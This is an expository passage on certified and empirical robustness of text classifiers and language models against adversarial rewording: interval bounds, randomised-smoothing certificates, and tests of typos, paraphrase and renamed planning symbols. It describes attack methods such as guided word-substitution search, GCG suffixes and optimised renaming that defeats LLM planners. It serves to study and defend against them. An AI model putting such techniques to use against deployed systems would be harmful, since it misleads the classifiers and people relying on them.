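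Forcing an attacker to make more queries protects a provider if each altered text is worth little to the attacker and works only once. It also helps if a query limit stops most attacks before they succeed, or if the delay gives staff time to respond. It helps much less against a spammer who can send one successful wording to a million people. The protection also depends on whichever available attack needs the fewest queries. Voting made TextFooler far less effective, but removing the scores does little to hinder an attacker who needs only labels.

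Making an attacker search longer does not prevent errors that occur without an attacker. If a customer happens to write "sluggish" and "terrific", the model mislabels the text on the first query, however long a search would have taken to find that wording.

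## Guarantees that hold whatever the attacker knows

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the correct label to every text in the permitted set S(x), including texts that no attack has tried. It covers the customer who happens to write "sluggish" and "terrific" as well as the attacker who searches for those words. The attacker's knowledge doesn't matter, because S(x) contains no adversarial examples to find, even for someone with the parameters, the training data and a full description of the defence. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) therefore offers the same guarantee against white-box and black-box attacks.

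Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which a method can supply this proof. It can't exceed worst-case accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 texts, the model classified every version in S(x) correctly for 30 texts. If a method proves this for 22 of them, certified accuracy is 22%. The true worst-case accuracy of 30% lies between this figure and the 45% accuracy measured under the attack. A text without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the method may have failed to prove that it is safe.

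### Why nobody can check every text

Running the classifier on every permitted text can prove a guarantee only when the set of texts is small. With five choices at each of 20 positions, counting the original word, there are 5²⁰ texts, or about 95 trillion, and checking them at a thousand a second would take about 3,000 years. Full-length reviews have far more permitted versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found a median of 10³¹ and a maximum of 10²⁷¹ for IMDB reviews.

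In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) checked every text where they could. They allowed up to three typing errors in a film-review sentence, each replacing a character with one particular neighbour on the keyboard, which gave as many as 1,436,026 versions of a sentence.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy when every version must be right |
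|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training looked excellent against HotFlip, the attack it had used, but almost two-thirds of the sentences that survived HotFlip had a damaging version that the attack missed. In one case, a single typo that changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" switched the label from negative to positive. The model in the last row was trained with a method that covers all the permitted texts at once. It lost about five points of ordinary accuracy, but HotFlip missed no damaging versions of its sentences.

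### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces the separate texts with ranges of numbers. For each word, the method computes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all permitted substitutes. In dimension j, the box runs from lⱼ, the lowest value among those embeddings, to uⱼ, the highest.

The method then works out the range of every number in the next layer. Suppose the layer calculates h = Σ aⱼxⱼ + b. The result is lowest when every number with a positive weight is at its minimum and every number with a negative weight is at its maximum:

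lowest h = Σ aⱼlⱼ (over positive aⱼ) + Σ aⱼuⱼ (over negative aⱼ) + b.

Swapping l and u gives the highest h. An activation function usually comes next. The common ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so the method can apply it directly to the two limits. At the end, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest, no permitted text can change the label.

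Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and an attacker may replace "superb", at (2.0, 1.4), with "terrific", at (1.6, 0.8).

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, after ReLU | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| h₂ = x₂ − 0.5x₁, before ReLU | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| h₂ after ReLU | 0 | 0.6 |
| "positive" score = h₁ − h₂ | **1.2** | 3.2 |
| "negative" score = h₂ + 0.5 | 0.5 | **1.1** |

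The method certifies the answer because the lowest positive score is just above the highest negative one. Both words have much wider margins. "Superb" scores 2.2 for positive and 0.9 for negative, and "terrific" scores 2.4 and 0.5. The narrow margin comes from the corner of the box at (1.6, 1.4), where there is no word.

The certificate fails if the attacker can also use "great", at (1.5, 1.0), even though all three words still produce the right label by at least one point. "Great" scores 1.75 for the right label and 0.75 for the wrong one, but adding it enlarges the box, and the two limits become 0.95 and 1.15.

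Ordinary training leaves almost no texts that this method can certify, so Jia and colleagues trained networks to keep the ranges narrow. They minimised

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets the balance, and let the boxes grow to full size gradually. They also added a layer that moves each word's embedding before the method draws the box, so that substitutes fit more tightly together. Without this step, no convolutional network got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

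The attacker in the tests could replace every word in an IMDB review with one of up to eight neighbours. The table shows the results for a convolutional network.

| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last network, the attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy on these reviews, and the proof gives a lower bound within a point of it. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. The guarantee came with a fall in ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%.

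Jia and colleagues considered a simpler guarantee, making the model treat all interchangeable words as one word. This was unworkable because chains of near-synonyms linked words with opposite meanings. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Boxes work well when an attacker may change every word, but they are far too large when the limit is two or three edits. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues therefore took each text with exactly one edit and multiplied its difference from the original by the number of edits allowed. The region between the resulting points contains every permitted text and is much smaller than the box.

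### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds also ignore dependencies between numbers. If two numbers in a layer both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method treats them as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1. The next layer may widen that range again. If each layer doubles the width, twelve layers widen it 4,096-fold, and the score ranges of all the classes overlap.

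For this reason, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT. Even among small models, those with longer chains of calculation did worse. Jia and colleagues certified 63.0% of IMDB reviews for a recurrent network, 11 percentage points fewer than for a convolutional network trained in the same way.

### Certifying a vote over masked copies

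Randomised smoothing certifies the majority vote over many randomly altered copies of a text, without using the network's internals. SAFER and RanMASK both use this kind of vote. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (2023), Zeng, Xu and colleagues derive the proof for RanMASK's masked copies.

Suppose a text has n words and each copy keeps k of them. There are C(n, k) ways to choose which to keep. If an attacker has altered d words, C(n − d, k) of these choices keep none of the altered ones. Those copies look the same whether they come from the original or the altered text, so they get the same labels. Only the other copies can change their votes, and their share is

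D = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).

If the correct label receives a share p of the votes on the original text, it receives at least p − D on any altered version, so it keeps its majority if p − D > 0.5. With n = 20, k = 2 and d = 2, the fraction is 153/190, so D is about 0.195. A vote share above about 0.695 therefore certifies the answer against any replacement of any two words. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it holds for BERT as well as for a small network.

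Each copy has to leave out most of the words. If each one keeps 10 of the 20 words, a single altered word appears in half of the copies, so D is 0.5 and even a unanimous vote provides no guarantee.

Zeng and colleagues use a lower threshold. Some copies that contain an altered word already voted for a wrong label before the attack, so altering them can't reduce the correct label's votes. They therefore subtract βD instead of D, where β is the share of correct votes on the original text among the copies that contain an altered word. They use p as an estimate of β, which lowers the threshold in the example to about 0.62.

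That estimate is sound only for words chosen at random. An attacker would alter the words that matter most, such as "superb", and the copies that keep those words may all have voted correctly before the change. A text with p = 0.65 passes the lower threshold, but an attacker who flipped the vote of every copy containing an altered word would leave the correct label with 0.65 − 0.195 = 0.455 of the votes. Certificates based on this estimate are therefore not strict proofs, although the 0.695 threshold does give one.

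Long texts have too many possible copies to check them all, so Zeng and colleagues sampled 5,000 and calculated a lower limit for p with 95% confidence. If the model classifies 72 of 100 sampled copies correctly, the lower limit is about 0.64, which is too low for the example. The same proportion of 5,000 copies (3,600) raises the limit to about 0.71, which is high enough. For each text, there is still up to a 5% chance that the limit is too high.

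Sampling also matters when the classifier is in use, because the guarantee covers the vote over all possible copies, while the classifier counts votes from only a sample. If an attack reduces the correct label's share of the full vote to 51%, a two-class vote over 100 sampled copies picks the wrong label almost 40% of the time.

Masking more words extends the guarantee but lowers accuracy. In the table, "words covered" is the number of altered words the method could certify for at least half of the texts. The classifier was RoBERTa.

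| Words masked | AG News accuracy | Words covered | SST-2 accuracy | Words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | – | – |

Many words in a news story indicate its topic, so a classifier can often identify the topic from a few of them. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word, and when a copy hides that word, the classifier has little evidence of the sentiment.

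### Synonyms, insertions and single characters

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies a vote over copies of a text, with each word drawn at random from a set of up to 100 related words. If a word and its permitted synonym have identical sets, swapping them doesn't affect the vote. If their sets overlap by 90%, two such swaps can change a label's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The correct label might lose that much while a rival gains it, so a lead of more than 0.38 guarantees that the two swaps can't change the answer.

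SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT against an attacker who could change every word, as long as each substitute was on the defender's list. The size of the sets strongly affects the results. With a convolutional network, sets of 20 words gave 88.47% ordinary accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy. Sets of 100 raised certified accuracy to 81.16% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, while sets of 1,000 reduced both figures to below 68%.

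Results from different papers are hard to compare because a shorter list of synonyms makes a certificate easier to obtain. The causal intervention paper reports 76.45% on IMDB, about seven points above the next-best method, although its comparison included SAFER.

A certificate that covers only replacements also no longer holds once an attacker inserts a word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) covers insertions and deletions too, by deleting random words from each copy instead of masking them. For r edits, the worst case is that all are replacements. If each word is deleted with probability q, the chance that all r replaced words are deleted is qʳ. The correct label can lose at most 1 − qʳ of the vote and a rival can gain at most the same, so the answer is safe if the lead exceeds 2(1 − qʳ). With q = 0.9, six edits require a lead of 0.94, and seven cannot be certified because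 the required lead would be more than 1.

At this deletion rate, the median guarantee was six word edits for spam emails, and accuracy fell only from 98.02% to 97.81%. For IMDB reviews, the median was two edits, and accuracy fell from 93.47% to 88.26%. Two words are less than 1% of an average IMDB review, while TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in Jin and colleagues' tests. Deleting 95% of the words raised the guarantee for spam to ten edits without lowering accuracy further. Ten edits is just above the nine well-chosen words that got half of the blocked spam past one of Lowd and Meek's filters, but a spammer can add more than ten.

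Huang, Marchant and colleagues also reran RanMASK on AG News with 90% of words masked. The median guarantee was four words, one fewer than Zeng and colleagues had found.

Text-CRS handles synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, using a different kind of random noise for each. It reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across three datasets, using BERT and a recurrent network. Huang, Marchant and colleagues object that its guarantees cover only some of the texts within a given number of edits. Under their definition, which requires a guarantee to cover all of those texts, Text-CRS certifies no edits for texts longer than two words. They disagree because Text-CRS limits how far an alteration may move the embeddings or the word order, and such a limit is hard to translate into a guarantee against "any two edits".

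*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures changes to a text by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The method calculates a limit G on how much one edit can change the correct class's lead over a rival. If the lead is 2.5 and G is 1, the lead survives two edits. G is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains, the usual version assumes numerical inputs and doesn't apply directly to text, so the method needs a distance between texts.

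Computing the certificate takes one run of the classifier. On AG News this took about 0.01 seconds per story, while checking every one-edit version took 29 seconds. But the certificate proved only 38.80% of stories safe against one edit and 13.93% safe against two, whereas the full check found 62.07% safe against one. Keeping G small also limited the network's accuracy on unedited stories to 74.80%.

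Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a less strict way of keeping G small on SST-2, by adding a penalty during training. The strongest penalty produced the highest certified accuracy in that comparison, 55.7%, but it did so because the model gave almost every sentence the same label.

| Method | Permitted edits | Model | Certified | Work per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (Jia and colleagues) | any number of listed synonyms | small convolutional network | 74.2% of IMDB reviews | about 0.005 seconds |
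| SAFER | any number of listed synonyms | BERT | 87.35% of IMDB reviews | 5,000 runs |
| RanMASK | any replacement of up to five words | RoBERTa | at least half of AG News stories | 6,000 runs |
| CERT-ED | any edits to up to two words | RoBERTa | at least half of IMDB reviews | 5,000 runs |
| Text-CRS | four word operations, within limits on embeddings and order | recurrent network, BERT | 81.7% on average | many runs on noisy copies |
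| Levenshtein method (Abad Rocamora and colleagues) | one character edit | one convolutional layer | 38.8% of AG News stories | one run |

### Certificates for large language models

Methods that track numbers through the network have not been extended to models of this size. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles for transformers, the design behind BERT and current language models. First, a transformer usually reads tokens of several characters, so such a method would need a limit on how much one edit can change the tokens. Second, transformers that read single characters perform poorly on some classification tasks. Third, a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

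Smoothing needs only the model's answers, so recent work builds on it. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models used as classifiers against changes to a small number of words. It masks random words, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, and takes the most common label. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary. A fixed rate of 90% leaves about four words of a typical AG News story but 38 of a 385-word article, so one rate is unlikely to suit both. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank texts, such as those that order search results.

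The number of runs is a much greater burden here than for BERT. At 5,000 runs per text, a service that certified a million messages a day would run its language model five billion times a day. Voting also requires answers that a program can count, so it suits a model that chooses a label better than one that writes a paragraph.

### What the proofs leave out

A certificate covers only the listed edits. If the defender's list omits a synonym that a customer or an attacker uses, the proof doesn't apply. These guarantees cover almost no paraphrases. "The acting is superb, though it is slow in places" means much the same as the original film review, but it is ten word edits away. For AG News stories, which are almost four times as long, the median guarantees of RanMASK and CERT-ED never exceeded five words.

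The proofs also assume that the permitted edits leave the correct label unchanged. This is doubtful for synonym lists, because substitutes may not keep a text's meaning. The problem is worse for guarantees against arbitrary edits, which cover edits that clearly reverse the meaning. Suppose RanMASK certifies the label "positive" for the film review against any change to one word. The certificate then guarantees that the classifier will still wrongly label the review "positive" when "dreadful" replaces "superb".

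Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. They note that sentiment may depend on a single adjective, while fake news detection usually draws on the whole text. A guarantee that no two edits will change the classifier's output is desirable for a long article that two edits couldn't turn from false to true. A good classifier should often lack that guarantee for a ten-word review, because two edits can reverse the review's sentiment and the output should then change.

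## Reliability of current language models under small changes of wording

Certificates cover few paraphrases and take a lot of computation for large models, so most evidence about the reliability of current language models comes from tests. "Reliable" can refer to three quantities. Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly in the one wording the test uses. Consistency is the share it answers correctly in all of several ordinary wordings. Worst-case accuracy is the share it answers correctly in every permitted wording, including those that only a deliberate search would find.

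### How the three measures are related

Write r(x) for the share of the permitted versions of a text x that a model gets wrong. If a test picks one version of each text at random, then:

- accuracy is the average of 1 − r(x);
- consistency over k random versions is the average of (1 − r(x))ᵏ;
- worst-case accuracy is the share of texts for which r(x) = 0.

Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly on the other two measures. The table compares two invented models. On every text, Model A gets 2% of the versions wrong. Model B gets every version of 2% of the texts wrong and makes no other mistakes.

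| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 98% |
| Consistency over 10 versions | 82% | 98% |
| Consistency over 100 versions | 13% | 98% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 98% |

An attacker who tries 100 independent versions of a text on model A finds an error with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The same 100 tries cannot cause a new error on model B, because it either answers every version correctly or was already wrong on the original text.

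Real models fall somewhere between the two, since some texts have many more failing versions than others. An attacker's tries may also depend on each other. If all 100 versions of the film review keep "superb", the word the classifier relies on most, nearly all of them will get the same answer, and the 100 tries may be only as likely to find a failure as a handful of independent ones.

An attacker can exploit this dependence with guided search. Suppose the classifier gets only one in a million of the review's 60 million versions wrong. A hundred random tries would then have about a 0.01% chance of finding an error. But a score-based attack such as TextFooler could still find one within a few dozen queries if each edit lowers the classifier's confidence on its own, as "terrific" and "sluggish" do. A low failure rate on random variants is therefore weak evidence of high worst-case accuracy.

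### From translation systems to prompts

Researchers measured the effect of ordinary errors before large language models existed. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) showed that translation systems failed on both artificial typing errors and the kind people really make. In 2023, the PromptRobust benchmark applied similar changes to language model prompts. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the benchmark showed that even minor changes, such as typing or grammatical errors, could lower performance by roughly 20% to 33% across a range of tasks.

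### Consistency on easy questions

Current models do much better on single questions, but they are less consistent than their accuracy suggests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or editing a string of letters. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people solved it. They then made variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of an image. A variant can have a different correct answer, so the test measures how consistently a model solves a type of question, not whether it repeats the same answer.

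The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four versions each. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

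The table shows five of the 18 models. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, give the expected score if all 16 answers were independent and the expected score if only the four versions were independent.

| Model | One try | Same question four times | All 16 answers | Expected, all independent | Expected, versions independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70.1% | 90.4% |
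| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 64.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 48.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 22.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

For the four stronger models, the last column is close to the real score. Repeating a question to one of these models reveals little because the new answer is usually as good as the first, whereas asking a slightly different version is almost like asking a new question. Across the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four versions, so the models generally had the ability being tested.

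Different models also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11. Adversarial examples transfer between models similarly, but here nobody had searched for a wording that would make several models fail.

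These figures overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already answered wrongly. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting the questions. More than half of the questions include an image, and mistakes in reading images, rather than wording, caused 73% of the wrong answers. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the 16-answer measure.

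People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try. The best models scored higher, even though the selection had removed the questions that people found hardest. People did not attempt the variants or repeat any question, so the test can't show whether they are more consistent than the models.

### Typing errors, rewording and irrelevant text

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one typing error into each of 10% of the words in a prompt, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. The table gives average accuracy over four tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and school mathematics.

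| Model | No errors | Neighbouring keys | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

In the smaller models, filler words such as "um" had almost no effect, so prompt length doesn't explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the losses to tokenization. A misspelling can split a familiar word into fragments that are rare in the model's training data, and the model's attention mechanism then gives those fragments too much weight.

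Some of the losses in mathematics may occur because changing the text also changes the correct answer. If "14 apples" becomes "41 apples", a model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong. Among problems that four small models had solved, swapped characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. This explanation applies less to the other tasks. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 23 points to neighbouring-key errors when choosing how a text continues.

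Rewording a problem can affect a model's accuracy more than reordering its premises. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reordering the premises of a logic problem changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2, although the correct answer stayed the same.

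The same experiments show that a small change in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. Irrelevant additions to the problem turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from correct to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to correct. Its accuracy therefore fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of problems it solved both with and without the additions was 14.8 points below its original accuracy. An attacker who could choose whether to include the irrelevant text for each problem would lower accuracy by the full 14.8 points. Some of the answers might have changed even without the additions, since a model that is guessing can give different answers to the same question.

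*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports hidden changes of this kind in newer models. Irrelevant text changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy by at most half a point at any level of reasoning. GPT-5.4's average accuracy changed by 2.1 points without reasoning and by at most 0.6 points with it. Both models would seem almost unaffected if judged by accuracy alone.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) expanded 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 tests for four models. The stronger models performed well under surface changes that preserved the meaning, but every model did worse under at least one kind of change.

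### Instructions to robots

Much larger effects appear in models that control robots, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested two of these models in simulation. One of them, π0.5, succeeded every time with the instruction "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". They tried each phrase in 50 arrangements of the scene.

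That pair is an extreme case because it came from a search. A language model used earlier results to propose phrases likely to produce different outcomes, and Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs on π0.5. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and they estimate that about 21 pairs would pass their significance test by chance. Chance can't explain a gap of 98 points, but it could explain many of the smaller ones. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of pairs differed significantly by at least 18 points. On other tasks, 5% did, about what chance would produce.

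The next table gives π0.5's success rates with different kinds of phrasing. The convoluted phrasings came from a language model instructed to overcomplicate them, and the best phrasings came from a search over many candidates.

| Tasks | Standard instruction | Convoluted phrasing | Best phrasing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuning data | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Not in the fine-tuning data | 52% | 48% | 66% |

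The model looks more consistent on unfamiliar tasks, but Watts and Cui suggest that instructions affect its behavior only where it has been trained to follow them. They cite an earlier test in which robot-control models did as well with nonsensical instructions as with paraphrases. A contrast set, in which the correct action changes with the wording, would expose consistency that comes from ignoring the instruction.

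Training on varied instructions doesn't fully solve the problem. The other model, π0, was trained on rephrased instructions, but its success rate still varied by up to 61 points between phrasings. Just changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised it by 44 points. Rewriting instructions into phrases that suit the model raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from the fine-tuning data. Both models learned to act from narrow collections of robot tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how a general-purpose language model handles a paraphrase.

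### Renaming the symbols in a planning problem

In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) changed the names in planning problems, such as finding a key and unlocking a door. Each problem defines its actions by their conditions and effects, so a conventional planning program can solve it whatever the names are.

Obadinma and Zhu used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rename every action, object and property, rewarding it when DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to produce a valid plan with the new names. They then tested the names on DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, so most of the damage depended on whether names chosen to defeat one model also worked against others. The table shows the share of problems solved without feedback or other help.

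| Model and task | Original names | Random English words | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, go to an object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, stack blocks | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, unlock a door | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| o4-mini, go to an object | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| o4-mini, stack blocks | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Success fell by more than 70% of its original value in eight of the 24 combinations of model, task and planning method, so the paper's headline figure of over 70% describes the worst cases. For o4-mini on block stacking, the optimised names reduced success barely more than random words did.

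Whether this counts as a small change depends on what must stay the same. The solution stays the same apart from the names, which is more than most synonym attacks can guarantee. But the attack replaces every name, and its reward favours names far from the original meaning, so the new problem doesn't meet either of the usual standards, visual or semantic similarity. A person would probably find it harder too. Obadinma and Zhu say they weren't strictly concerned with whether anyone would notice the changes.

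The experiment is better evidence about reasoning without familiar words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses uninformative names to test whether a model can plan from the structure of a problem alone. DeepSeek-R1 could do the necessary steps separately. When Obadinma and Zhu asked it to translate the optimised names into ordinary ones, it recovered most of the meanings, and it then solved the translated problems at a high rate.

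The results also show that a test using only random names can miss most of a model's weakness. On the door task, random names lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 10 points, while names optimised by guided search lowered it by 69, even though both replaced the same symbols.

### Model size, adversarial training and reasoning time

Larger models are usually more accurate, but size alone doesn't reliably make them harder to attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compared classifiers built from Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion. The GCG attack added ten tokens to the end of each text. On film reviews, it succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on almost every text and against the largest on less than 20%. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.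 On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Accuracy would not have predicted this. The smallest and largest Pythia models were at least 98% and 99% accurate on unaltered spam data.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attack put its tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. Training did not reliably protect any model when the tokens were at the beginning. Training for a specific task can help even without adversarial examples. Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 more accurate and harder for PivotAttack to fool.

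The attacker's success rate also rose smoothly with the amount of computation used. If the defender of a given model doubled the computation for adversarial training, an attacker could restore a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence could eventually take less computation than attack if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested. The added tokens were usually gibberish, so the experiment shows how model size affects a search for errors, not how it affects reliability under ordinary rewording.

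Evidence is mixed on whether larger models handle typing errors better. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only about one point, but swapped characters lowered its mathematics score by 13 points. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between size and robustness among small open models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that increasing model size alone doesn't solve the problem in Korean, where a typing error can break up a syllable.

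Longer reasoning seems to help with some errors but not others. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* cites *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* as evidence that longer reasoning can reliably improve resistance to attack. On the mathematical and symbolic questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for 16 correct answers from 55.1% to 97.5%. On questions about images, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

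In the typing-error experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning than without it. But each average covers only 400 questions. With neighbouring-key errors, the two settings differed by 5.7 points, about twice the standard error if the two sets of answers are independent, so the result needs a larger test. A plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that reasoning corrects mistakes in working out an answer but can't restore information that the model misread or that the typing error destroyed.

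### Are the failures disappearing or only becoming rarer?

Recent progress supports the view that current models are becoming reliable and that their remaining failures are temporary. On the 16-answer measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, up from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. A user who rewords an easy question is now much less likely to get a wrong answer.

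The other interpretation is that models fail less often on average, but a search can still find failures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) supports this with factual questions, using a language model trained to write paraphrases that expose errors in other models. Stronger models generally made fewer mistakes on a single paraphrase, but still gave a wrong answer to at least one of five paraphrases often enough to matter. The optimised names in planning problems and the steady gains from using more computation in attacks also support this interpretation.

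The two readings agree about the average but differ about the worst case. Suppose a new model reduces the share of failing versions of a text from 2% to 0.2%. An attacker making 100 random tries would then succeed 18% of the time instead of 87%, but 1,000 tries would bring the chance back to 86%. Random search therefore needs about ten times as many tries. The improvement may hinder a guided search much less, if the attacker can still use the model's answers to find the remaining failures.

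The second reading fits the evidence from searches better, but those searches provide little evidence about the newest models because they targeted older or smaller ones, and some allowed changes much larger than a paraphrase. The tests of GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 used a fixed set of variants and did not search for new ones against each model. High consistency on those variants is good evidence that the models are reliable when users reword questions at random, but it doesn't show how they would do against an attacker who keeps trying new wordings.
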